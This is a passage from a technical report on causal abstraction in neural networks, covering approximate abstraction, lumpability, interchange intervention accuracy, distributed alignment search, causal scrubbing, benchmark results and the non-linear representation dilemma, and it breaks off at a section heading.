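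Other variables have the same problem as cholesterol. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask which policies would count as interventions on gross national product. They also note that the temperature at a sensor usually matches the region's average temperature when nobody interferes, but heating only the air around the sensor changes its reading and hardly affects the average. A claim about "the effect of temperature" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the temperature is changed.

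### Approximate abstraction

Few useful descriptions meet the core condition exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the two sides are. They choose a distance *d* between coarse-grained states and define the error as

the largest value of *d*(τ(*L*(ω(*i*))), *H*(*i*)) over all allowed interventions and contexts,

with the contexts of the two models paired in the way that makes this value smallest. *H* is an α-approximate abstraction if the error is at most α. For a τ-abstraction the error is zero. The choice of distance depends on what the researcher cares about, since an error in a variable that does not matter can have a weight of zero.

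The largest error may come from an intervention that nobody would make. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could raise the average temperature to 70°F, but a heater with a fan warms the air more evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version in which the modeller assigns a probability to each way of carrying out a coarse-grained intervention. For each coarse-grained intervention, this version averages the error over those ways and over the contexts, then it takes the largest of these averages. Geiger and colleagues give a more general definition that allows averaging over all the interventions.

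For some descriptions, the average error is fairly close to the worst error. Geiger and colleagues consider a description that adds two whole numbers after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 15, it gives 10 + 10 = 20, while the true sum, 32, rounds down to 30. If all final digits are equally likely, an error of 10 occurs 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst is 10.

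They can also be very far apart. In Xia and Bareinboim's example, the risk is 0.9 for a diet that raises only LDL and 0.1 for one that raises only HDL. Suppose one coarse-grained model predicts a risk of 0.9 whenever someone sets the total to 1, and another predicts 0.5. The table gives the error in each model's predicted risk for two invented mixtures of diets.

| Predicted risk | Worst-case error | Average error if 95% of diets raise LDL | Average error if 50% of diets raise LDL |
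|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When 95% of the diets raise LDL, the first model's worst-case error is twenty times its average error. It is ten times as accurate as the second model on average but half as accurate in the worst case. Its average error rises tenfold if the mixture of diets changes, even though the model and the biology stay the same. An average error therefore means little unless we know which interventions it covers and how often each occurs.

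For people who care mainly about serious mistakes, Beckers and colleagues offer another measure, the probability that the error meets or exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and 95% of diets raise LDL, that probability is 5% for the first model and zero for the second.

They also examine simplifying a model in two stages, as with the ideal gas law. One can first approximate by assuming that gas particles collide without friction, then abstract by replacing their kinetic energies with a temperature. If the abstraction comes first and is exact, any error in the later approximation carries over unchanged. If the approximation comes first, a small error in the fine-grained model can become a large one, because τ may map two nearby fine-grained states to coarse-grained states that are far apart.

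## How do the physical conditions compare with the causal one?

We can write each physical or causal condition as a requirement on the members of a fibre, which is the set of fine-grained states that share one coarse-grained state.

| Condition | What must hold within each fibre | Weights on the members |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium consistency | The members' probabilities add up to that of the coarse-grained state | Boltzmann weights |
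| Weak lumpability | The members, mixed in suitable proportions, give a memoryless coarse-grained future | Those of a suitable starting distribution |
| Strong lumpability | Every member has the same probabilities for the next coarse-grained state | None |
| Causal abstraction | Every member gives the same coarse-grained outcome under every allowed intervention | None |

Any grouping of atoms can satisfy equilibrium consistency, because the potential of mean force only has to reproduce a total. Strong lumpability and causal abstraction exclude most groupings, because a single member that behaves differently from the rest of its group violates both conditions.

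A fibre can have a great many members. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives the example of a 30-hertz brain rhythm, which does not determine exactly when each neuron fires.

### From lumpability to interventions

For a Markov chain, strong lumpability is the same as the causal condition when interventions set the chain's whole state. The derivation is this report's own, but its result is Kemeny and Snell's theorem, which Atay and colleagues restate.

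Treat the chain as a causal model in which each state depends on the previous state and some fresh randomness. Suppose we may put the chain into any state *x* at any time, and that this counts as putting the coarse-grained model into τ(*x*). Let *p*(*x*, *y*′) be the total probability of moving from *x* to any member of the group *y*′ in one step, and let *q*(*y*, *y*′) be the coarse-grained model's probability of moving from *y* to *y*′. The two models agree about the next step if and only if

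*p*(*x*, *y*′) = *q*(τ(*x*), *y*′) for every *x* and *y*′.

The right-hand side is the same for all members of a fibre, so the left-hand side must be too, which is strong lumpability. Conversely, if the chain is strongly lumpable, we can use the shared probabilities as *q*. Whichever member of *y*′ the chain reaches, its next step again follows *q*, so the models give the same probabilities for all future steps.

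This is agreement between probability distributions, as in the definition by Rubenstein and colleagues. Agreement in every context is stricter. In the original three-state chain, *a* and *b* both lead to *c* with probability 0.2. If a random number between 0 and 1 decides each move, *a* could lead to *c* when the number is below 0.2 and *b* when it is above 0.8. The same random number can then give different outcomes for *a* and *b*, even though their probabilities match. In a network without randomness, each input has only one context, so the two kinds of agreement are equivalent.

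Weak lumpability is not enough for causal abstraction. The machine that tosses a coin one step ahead is weakly lumpable, but its two states that show heads lead to different next tosses. Putting the machine into either state counts as setting the visible toss to heads. The coarse-grained model then predicts even odds for the next toss, which is wrong for both states.

The model would correctly predict the result of an intervention that sets the visible toss to heads and picks the hidden next toss fairly. More generally, a chain that is weakly lumpable from its steady state passes the causal test if each intervention draws a member of the fibre in steady-state proportions. The altered three-state chain fails even under this condition. Drawing *a* or *b* in those proportions gives the right chance of leaving on the first step, 0.356, but if the chain stays, its chance of leaving on the second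 step is 0.386, not 0.356.

The closest published result to this derivation is by Rosas and colleagues, who prove that a system has causally closed levels if and only if its classes of histories with the same forecast can be strongly lumped. They define causal closure in terms of prediction and assume that the system's statistics do not change over time. The derivation above needs neither the predictive definition nor this assumption, because it lets us put the chain into states that it would rarely visit by itself.

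Most interventions on a network change only part of a layer, but the argument still works if each coarse-grained variable has its own cluster of neurons, as in a constructive abstraction. Overwriting one cluster leaves the layer in some complete state, and strong lumpability guarantees the right coarse-grained outcome from that state.

### Averaging over a fibre that disagrees

Xia and Bareinboim's 2025 paper, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, drops the abstract invariance condition, so members of a fibre may have different effects. A coarse-grained intervention then means drawing a member of the fibre at random and setting that value, instead of setting one fixed fine-grained value. This is called a soft intervention.

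Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and an analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" wants to know how often claims would succeed if everyone had a cheap plan. The answer depends on how often a cheap plan is plan 1 rather than plan 2.

| Share of customers on | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
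|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Company 2 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Xia and Bareinboim consider several ways to choose the plan. Always using the better or the worse plan would be arbitrary. Leaving each customer on the cheap plan they would have picked anyway doesn't cover customers who would have picked the expensive one. It also requires knowing how people choose, which analysts usually don't.

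One could instead weight the plans by their overall popularity. If the companies are equally large, this gives each cheap plan a weight of one half and a success rate of 0.5. But it gives 0.5 for each company separately as well, although company 1 sells mostly the good cheap plan. Xia and Bareinboim therefore let the weights depend on the direct causes of the variable, here the company:

weight of *x* = *P*(*x* | τ(*x*) = the chosen coarse value, direct causes of *x*).

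For company 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For company 2, the success rate is 0.26.

Conditioning on a variable's direct causes is not always enough. Suppose the data record each customer's hospital instead of the company, and the company determines both the hospital and the range of plans. The hospital then predicts the plan without causing it, and the formula gives 0.5 for both hospitals. The full definition restores 0.74 and 0.26 by also conditioning on hidden causes that the variable shares with others, in this case the company.

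Xia and Bareinboim prove that, with these weights, one can always construct a coarse-grained model that agrees with the fine-grained one on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question. The agreement is exact because the definition of an intervention now includes the average. If a company 1 customer is put on plan 2, their success rate is still 0.1, not 0.74.

The construction can also change the causal graph. In the fine-grained model, the company affects claims only through the plan. The coarse-grained model needs an extra arrow from company to claims, because the company gives information about which cheap plan a customer has. Memory arises in the same way in a chain that is not lumpable. The past helps to predict the future because it gives information about which member of the fibre the system is in.

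Xia and Bareinboim tested the extra arrow on coloured images of handwritten digits, reducing each image to "light" or "dark". A model without the arrow could not learn the right answer. With the arrow, the model's error fell as the amount of data grew and was lower than that of a model trained on the full images.

### The same weights as in the potential of mean force

The simplest version of this weighting, with no direct causes, is the one behind the potential of mean force. This identification is also this text's own. For atoms at equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement *r*, given that its beads are at *R*, is

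e^(−*u*(*r*)/*kT*) / Σ e^(−*u*(*r*′)/*kT*),

where the sum runs over the fibre of *R*. These are the weights that turn the forces on the atoms into the mean force on a bead. Atay and colleagues define the coarse-grained dynamics of a system in a similar way, by weighting fine-grained states by their probabilities.

Both averages therefore depend on the conditions that set the weights, which is one source of the transferability problem. In the insurance example, if company 1's share of customers rises from 50% to 70%, the overall success rate under cheap plans rises from 0.5 to 0.596, though no plan has changed. A strongly lumpable description doesn't have this problem, since an average of equal numbers is the same for any weights.

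There is a physical reason to trust the weights in the bead example. If somebody holds the beads in place, the atoms around them eventually settle into Boltzmann proportions, whatever arrangement they started from. The weights in the insurance example, by contrast, are an assumption about how someone would choose among plans. A network is closer to the insurance example because, when a programmer overwrites a layer, the later layers receive exactly the activations the programmer wrote, and nothing mixes them with the other activations in the fibre first.

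Natural weights are also no substitute for the intervention itself. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers an analyst who "sets" a total by waiting until its parts happen to add up to the right value. If the parts have no effect on the outcome but share a cause with it, the analyst will see an effect that does not exist.

In the decoy adder, for example, the output ignores the hidden unit that holds *a* + *b*. If all digits are equally likely, the average output is 7.5 on inputs where the unit happens to hold 3, and 13.5 where it holds 9. The unit therefore seems to affect the output when its value is only observed, but overwriting that value does not change the output. Xia and Bareinboim avoid this mistake by using natural probabilities only to choose a member of the fibre, which they then set by intervention.

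### Layers as time steps

To apply the physical conditions to a network, we can treat each layer as one step in time. The state at each step has to include everything that later layers use. For GPT-2 small on the three-number addition task, that means every activation in a layer. Unlike a molecule or an ordinary Markov chain, the network applies a different rule at each step, and the description may use a different state map at each layer.

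A trained network lacks three things that the physical results often rely on:

- It has no equilibrium distribution. GPT-2 small stops after twelve layers, and its activations have no natural frequencies apart from those of the inputs somebody chooses to run.
- It has no known gap between fast and slow variables. Memory becomes friction only if the discarded variables settle quickly, and nobody has shown that some activations settle within a few layers.
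- It has no built-in locality. A neuron can affect any neuron in the next layer, so there is no obvious buffer to put between a block and its surroundings.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that AI systems are fully observable and perfectly manipulable, which is rare in the natural sciences. A chemist can read and set every atom in a simulation, but the simulation is only a model of the molecule, whereas the program that runs a network is the network itself.

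Interventions on a network are also repeatable. A researcher can run the same input twice, changing only one activation between runs, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient two diets under identical conditions. The researcher can therefore compare two members of a fibre directly, without estimating an average effect from different individuals.

Being able to observe a system's parts isn't enough to understand it. Méloux and colleagues cite Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Although they could observe every part of it and its design was modular, the methods did not recover its high-level organisation.

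### What carries over

The strong lumpability theorem also holds for neural networks, because its proof doesn't assume equilibrium and allows a different rule at each step. For a network without randomness, the strong lumpability condition reduces to Israeli and Goldenfeld's commuting-square condition, applied from one layer to the next. If this condition holds at every layer, for every activation pattern that an allowed intervention can produce, the description is correct for the whole run.

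An approximate version transfers too. Suppose each layer adds an error of at most ε, and each step of the description magnifies existing errors by at most a factor *K*. After *n* layers, the error is at most

ε(1 + *K* + *K*² + … + *K*^(*n*−1)).

For twelve layers, this is 12ε if *K* = 1 and 4,095ε if *K* = 2. Small errors at each layer therefore do not guarantee a small overall error unless the description also keeps errors from growing.

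Some networks meet the exact condition. Rosas and colleagues analyse the Hopfield network, a model of memory whose neurons switch on and off repeatedly. A formula sets its weights from the patterns it stores, so each neuron's input depends only on how closely the current activity resembles each pattern. With five patterns, five numbers, one for each resemblance, are enough to predict how the resemblances will change, however many neurons there are. By the derivation above, these numbers also predict the effect of overwriting all the neurons.

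Averages usually fail. Atay and colleagues point out that many models of brain tissue replace the average response of a group of neurons with the response to their average input, though the two generally differ if the response is nonlinear. For example, suppose two neurons each output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 2 and −2 have the same average as inputs of 0 and 0, but the average output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

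Other results from physics also apply here, but only as tests for detecting bad descriptions. Atay and colleagues prove that the memory in a coarse-grained process never exceeds the information that the fine-grained state adds about the process's next step. So if a coarse-grained value from an earlier layer improves predictions that already use the current one, some fibre must contain members that behave differently. The absence of memory does not prove that a description is good, as the coin machine example shows.

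Force matching suggests a similar check, because the error left after a flexible fit measures how much the members of a fibre differ. In a network without randomness, an exact description would leave no error. One can also refit the description on a different mix of inputs, much as a chemist might change the temperature. If the fitted rule changes even though both mixes cover the same coarse-grained states, the description was averaging over differing members of a fibre.

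These checks use only undisturbed runs, so the decoy adder would pass all of them. Méloux and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known valid and invalid descriptions. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the two, and only if they also tested the variables that the description leaves out. Those variables matter because changing them moves the system to another member of the same fibre.

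The results that depend on equilibrium or relaxation remain analogies. One can define an "energy" for activations as minus the logarithm of how often they occur, but it would depend on the chosen inputs as much as on the network. The relation between friction and noise requires thermal equilibrium. Legoll and Lelièvre's error bound requires the discarded variables to keep relaxing within each fibre, and they have no time to do so in a layer that runs once. Renormalisation also remains an analogy, at least until there is an agreed notion of scale for networks.

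## How is causal abstraction tested on a trained network?

To carry out an intervention such as "set *S* to 9", a researcher has to know which activations to write into the network. This is easy with the left adder, whose first hidden unit holds *a* + *b* as an ordinary number. In GPT-2 small, nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations stands for 9, so researchers run the network on an input whose intermediate sum is 9 and copy the activations from that run.

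### Moving a value between two runs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the source and record some of its activations, then run it on the base with the recorded values replacing those activations. We do the same to the description, running it on the base with one variable set to the value it takes on the source.

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and we replace the base's value of *a* + *b* with the source's value, 9. Under the description "first add *a* and *b*, then add *c*", the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Copying the left adder's first hidden unit from source to base gives 12. The same copy in the decoy adder leaves the output at 6, because its output doesn't depend on that unit.

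A single trial is weak evidence, because the output can match the prediction by coincidence. The right adder has no unit for *a* + *b*, but if someone mistook its *b* + *c* unit for one, the output in this trial would be 1 + 11 = 12, as predicted. The two match because *a* and *c* are both 3 higher in the source than in the base. If the source is (4, 5, 7), the prediction is still 12, but the right adder outputs 13.

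Researchers therefore run many trials and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = trials in which the network's output matches the description's / all trials.

With digits from 0 to 9 there are a million pairs of base and source, few enough to work out the IIA exactly.

| Network | Unit moved as "*a* + *b*" | Output in the first trial | IIA over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left adder | *a* + *b* | 12 | 100% |
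| Decoy adder | *a* + *b* | 6 | 6.7% |
| Right adder | *b* + *c* | 12 | 6.7% |
| Right adder | *a* | 9 | 10% |

The decoy adder's 6.7% comes entirely from pairs in which *a* + *b* is the same in both inputs, so the description predicts no change. If a variable has only two values, such pairs can easily make up half of a random sample, and an IIA of 50% may be no evidence for the description.

Pîslar and colleagues point out that the theory of causal abstraction does not settle which interventions to test. One argument for using values copied from the network's run on another input is that this source input and the description together determine what the values mean. Another is that a component then only takes values it could really have, which is not true if a researcher adds noise or writes in a constant.

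### Finding where a network stores a variable

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to a 2020 study of language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Papers from 2021 and 2022 developed the theory and applied it to harder sentences and to computer vision. The researchers had to work out for themselves which neurons to test, and a wrong guess could make them miss real structure.

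Distributed alignment search, or DAS, automates the guess. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, motivate it with the small network described earlier that checks whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, but with the rotation reversed. Its hidden units now hold

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂,
*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

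and the output is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and move *x*₁. Both stored inputs should now be 1, so the description predicts "true". But copying *h*₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false". If we first undo the rotation, then swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the hidden units hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true".

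Only one of the 16 possible pairs exposes the mistake, so treating *h*₁ as *x*₁ gives a high IIA of 94% even though the alignment is wrong.

In a trained network nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a description, one of its variables, a layer, and a number *k* of coordinates in which to look for the variable.
2. Start from a random rotation of the layer's activations. Run a base and a source, rotate both sets of activations, replace *k* of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
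3. Compare the output with the description's prediction for the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's weights and the description stay fixed.
4. After many such steps, measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to choosing *k* directions. If *P* is the projection onto them, the swap replaces the base's activations *h* with

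*h* + *P*(*h*′ − *h*),

where *h*′ is the source's activations.

The last step matters because the search fits many parameters. In the GPT-2 addition experiment, Pîslar and colleagues looked for 256 directions in a space of 4,608 activations, which means fitting about 1.2 million numbers.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that decide whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. A A B B and A B C D count as true, but A B C C does not. In the natural description, the network checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the answers. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best result from a search over groups of neurons was 60%. These are scores on the training pairs, so they show that a suitable rotation exists for those pairs, but not how well it works on others.

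Geiger and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model, on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their description has two yes/no variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether the first word implies the second. DAS again reached 100%. But when they searched inside the coordinates for the second variable, they found a part that behaved like the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. BERT was storing the two words there rather than whether one implies the other. Copying both words from one input to another also carries over whether the first implies the second, so an intervention can succeed on coordinates that store only the information needed to compute a variable. The same check on the matching task gave chance accuracy, which suggests that those networks do store whether a pair is equal.

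As a control, they ran DAS on untrained networks. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The control is therefore reassuring only for layers that are not too large.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually test the prediction that the output will change in a particular way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead tests the prediction that the network's behaviour will stay the same when one activation is replaced with another that the description implies is interchangeable. The researchers make all the replacements that the description permits and measure how well the network still performs.

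Suppose we claim that the adder's first hidden unit holds *a* + *b*, its last holds *c*, and the other hidden units are irrelevant. On the input (1, 2, 3), we may replace the first unit's value with its value on (3, 0, 8), because *a* + *b* is 3 in both cases. The activation patterns before and after the replacement are in the same fibre, so the output should still be 6. We may replace the value of any supposedly irrelevant unit with its value on any other input.

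The decoy adder fails both tests, but for different reasons. It fails under interchange interventions because moving *a* + *b* has no effect. Under scrubbing, replacing the first unit is harmless, as the description predicts, and the decoy fails only when we replace the middle unit, which the network uses but the description leaves out.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to study how a small language model continues repeated patterns in text and how another network classifies sequences of parentheses. Researchers can use the method without predicting what the network will output after a swap, but a vague description can pass easily. For example, a description in which every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it cannot fail.

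### Results on a shared benchmark

Researchers used to test their methods on tasks they chose themselves, which made results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, the models and the pairs of inputs. In its causal-variable track, researchers submit a transformation of a model's activations and the coordinates they think hold a given variable. The organisers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on a private test set, leaving out inputs that the model gets wrong.

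One variable in the description is the carry in two-digit addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, moving the carry from the source to the base replaces a 1 with a 0, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Half of the pairs are random, and the description predicts no change for half of those. For the other half of the pairs, it always predicts a change. A swap with no effect would therefore match the description's predictions on about 25% of all pairs.

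Another variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. To separate position from the answer's letter, some sources label their choices with different letters. Suppose the base has choices A, B, C and D, with D correct, and the source has choices W, X, Y and Z, with X correct. Transferring the position from the source to the base should make the model answer B, while transferring the letter should make it answer X.

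Later in 2025, the benchmark became the basis of a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the causal-variable track, with two versions of DAS that used non-linear functions during training. The table gives the IIA in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The columns for neurons and sparse features give results for methods that can only select existing coordinates, not learn new ones.

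| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | All activations at once | Better of the two 2025 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% | 94% |
| Position of the answer, school science questions | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% | not entered |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% | 89% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% | 79% |
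| Language of a city | 70% | 64% | 57% | 57% | 79% |
| Carry in addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% | 65% |

DAS beats the other original methods throughout, which is unsurprising because only DAS learns its coordinates from the description's predictions. The sparse autoencoder result is more informative, because researchers designed these features to be more meaningful units than plain neurons, yet they did no better.

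The scores for cities are less impressive than they look, because a swap with no effect would score about 50%. In half of those trials, the prompt is about a different attribute from the one that was moved, so the answer should stay the same.

The evidence for a carry variable is weak. Llama-3.1 reached 65% at best, and Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model from Google, as no better than chance. The description may be wrong because the models add without carrying, or the search may have failed because they store the carry in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. We cannot tell which from a low IIA. The only 2025 entry for this variable did no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a very flexible non-linear map may compute a variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

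### Finding the inputs on which a description holds

A description with an IIA of 70% could be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. Early studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded, so a single failed swap was enough to exclude an input. Pîslar and colleagues developed a less strict version of this search for the GPT-2 model that adds three numbers. Each order of addition fitted that model only partly.

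One method combines several simple descriptions into one and assigns each input to whichever suits it. Inputs that suit none go to a trivial description, which specifies no intermediate steps. The share of inputs that get a non-trivial description is the combined description's coverage, also called its strength. Greater coverage makes the claim about the network stronger but usually lowers the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

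To assign the inputs, they first test each description on every pair, swapping in both directions. With 1,000 possible inputs, that takes about a million swaps per description. A greedy search then builds the largest group it can find whose members can be swapped with each other at a chosen IIA, removes that group, and repeats with the remaining inputs.

The clearest gains came from a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)". When every swap had to succeed, no single description covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs. One combination of two descriptions covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When the required IIA was only 80%, every description covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference.

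These percentages come from groups that the search selected because their swaps succeed, and the score counts only swaps within a group. The search also produces a list of inputs but no rule for deciding which description applies to a new input.

Li, Tan and colleagues add such a rule in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They keep the inputs that the model answers correctly, link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and search for "buckets" in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the bucket is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

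Li and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", where *p*, *q* and *r* each state whether two tokens match or differ. One direction in layer 7 seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. They then bucketed the inputs by whether "*p* and *q*" was true. When it is false, the final answer is *r*, so the direction apparently holds only *r*. If the three statements are independent and each is true half the time, such a direction should have an IIA of 81%, which is close to the measured value and supports this interpretation. Finally, they applied the method to "*p* and *q*" and recovered the whole formula step by step.

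A harder test used a version of Gemma-2 2B and prompts made of ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" In the description, the model finds the position of the relevant sentence and looks up the name there. Only 24% of the pairs were linked. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences or the last, and the description mostly failed for those in the middle. On new prompts, inputs selected by the rule "first three or last" had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by a classifier using sparse autoencoder features had an IIA of 98%.

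That is good evidence, because moving a position from the first sentence to the last should change the answer. High scores within a bucket can also be uninformative. In the same paper, a direction for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs in Llama-3.1, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities are English-speaking, swapping the language should change nothing, so even a swap with no effect would pass. Li and colleagues therefore treat the direction as a failure, because it separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

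Bucketing also depends on the researcher's choice of task and initial description. Li and colleagues mostly tested descriptions with a single intermediate variable, and they expect large, accurate buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### What interchange interventions leave out

Even a perfect score on every possible pair would not establish a constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull define a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which holds when two models agree under all interchange interventions, including ones that take different variables from different sources. They prove that it is equivalent to a constructive abstraction restricted to internal values that the fine-grained model produces on some input.

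Suppose we alter the left adder so that it outputs 0 whenever its first hidden unit exceeds 18. With digits as inputs, the unit never exceeds 18, so the altered network still has an IIA of 100%. But if someone writes 25 into the unit, the description predicts 25 + *c* and the network outputs 0. This mismatch matters to someone who plans to control the network by writing in their own values, or to run it on larger numbers, but not to someone who only wants to know how it adds digits.

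The restriction applies to each moved value, not to the network's state as a whole. After a swap, some of a layer's activations come from one run and the rest from another, and that combination might not occur on any input.

Most experiments also test less than an interchange abstraction requires. They usually compare only the final outputs, not the description's other variables, and they often intervene on one variable at a time. The IIA is an average, so a description can score 99% and still always fail on one rare kind of input. Researchers estimate the IIA from a sample of pairs, so they should report a confidence interval. Because both the benchmark and the bucketing method discard inputs that the model gets wrong, their scores don't show how the model arrives at its mistakes.

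## Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for variables by rotating a layer's activations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that allowing every such map can make the test uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map gives a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

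### How a map can supply a missing step

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that shows how this can happen. It does the matching task from the first DAS experiments, which is to answer "true" if two pairs of objects both match or neither does. The circuit computes two intermediate values. The first is 1 if the first pair matches, and the second is 1 if the answer is "true". The circuit outputs the second value and never uses the first.

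The natural description instead checks each pair and compares the results, but no part of the circuit stores whether the second pair matches. The two stored values still determine this, because the second pair matches exactly when those values are equal. The alignment map can therefore keep the first value and replace the second with 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not. Applying the map again restores the original values, so it is invertible.

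On A A B B, the circuit stores 1 and 1. Suppose we set "the first pair matches" to 0. The description predicts "false", because only one pair now matches. Overwriting only the circuit's first value would not change the output. Instead, we use the alignment map to translate the stored values into the new coordinates, where they are also 1 and 1. We then set the first coordinate to 0 and translate back. The circuit now holds 0 and 0 and outputs "false", as predicted.

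The same trick works for every input and every swap, so the IIA is 100%, but only because the map overwrites the stored answer with the one the description predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the fine-grained model represents each coarse-grained variable.

A rotation cannot do this. Suppose the circuit stores 1 and 1, and we move the value of "the second pair matches" from another input, the source. If the source stores 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, the output has to become "false". Under a linear map, the effect of a source that stores 0 and 0 is the sum of the effects of those two sources, so it pushes the output even further towards "false". But according to the description the output should be "true", because the second pair matches in that source.

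### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem extends this trick to any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Every layer is injective, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every layer is surjective onto the outputs. For each possible output, some pattern of activations in that layer makes the network give it.
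- The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables gets a coordinate of its own, later steps go in later layers, and every layer has a coordinate to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the alignment map one layer at a time. An example is a network that adds three numbers, with the description "first add *a* and *b*, then add *c*", the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6).

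1. Give every activation pattern that the network reaches a new set of coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. There is enough room, because the patterns are countable and the real numbers are not. The coordinate for *S* then encodes all of (4, 5, 6) on the source, and the spare coordinate encodes all of (1, 2, 3) on the base.
2. Copy the *S* coordinate from source to base. No input produces the resulting mixture, so we are still free to choose which activations it stands for.
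3. Work out the description's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12, and translate the mixture into unused activations that make the network output 12. Surjectivity guarantees that one such pattern exists. Slightly different activations give the same output, so there is a whole region of them and the supply never runs out.

The finished map is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers. The network only needs to be able to output 12 when someone sets its activations to suitable values.

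The toy adders violate one of the five assumptions, injectivity. The right adder's hidden units hold *a* and *b* + *c*, so the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both give hidden values of 1 and 5, although *a* + *b* is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. No map can recover *a* + *b* from those hidden values, so the right adder can't be matched to an algorithm that adds *a* and *b* first.

Language models seem to erase much less of their input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is injective with probability 1. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method for recovering the exact prompt from a model's internal states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the conditions of an injectivity proof by Nikolaou and colleagues.

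Injectivity is also a weak requirement because any difference in activations counts, however small. Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. But in the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that agreed on whether each pair matched were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that disagreed. The theorem treats information that the network has almost discarded as fully available.

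The other assumptions are mostly easy to meet. Texts and digital images are countable. Surjectivity can fail in language models because the last layer has fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so some tokens might never get the highest score. Grivas and colleagues found that this is rare in practice. The requirement that the algorithm fit in the network does rule out some algorithms. For example, a chain of twenty successive steps cannot be matched to the twelve layers of GPT-2 small.

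The last assumption, that the network solves the task, matters only for runs without interventions. IIA measures accuracy on runs with interventions, so a network that fails the task can still get a high score.

### Learning the maps

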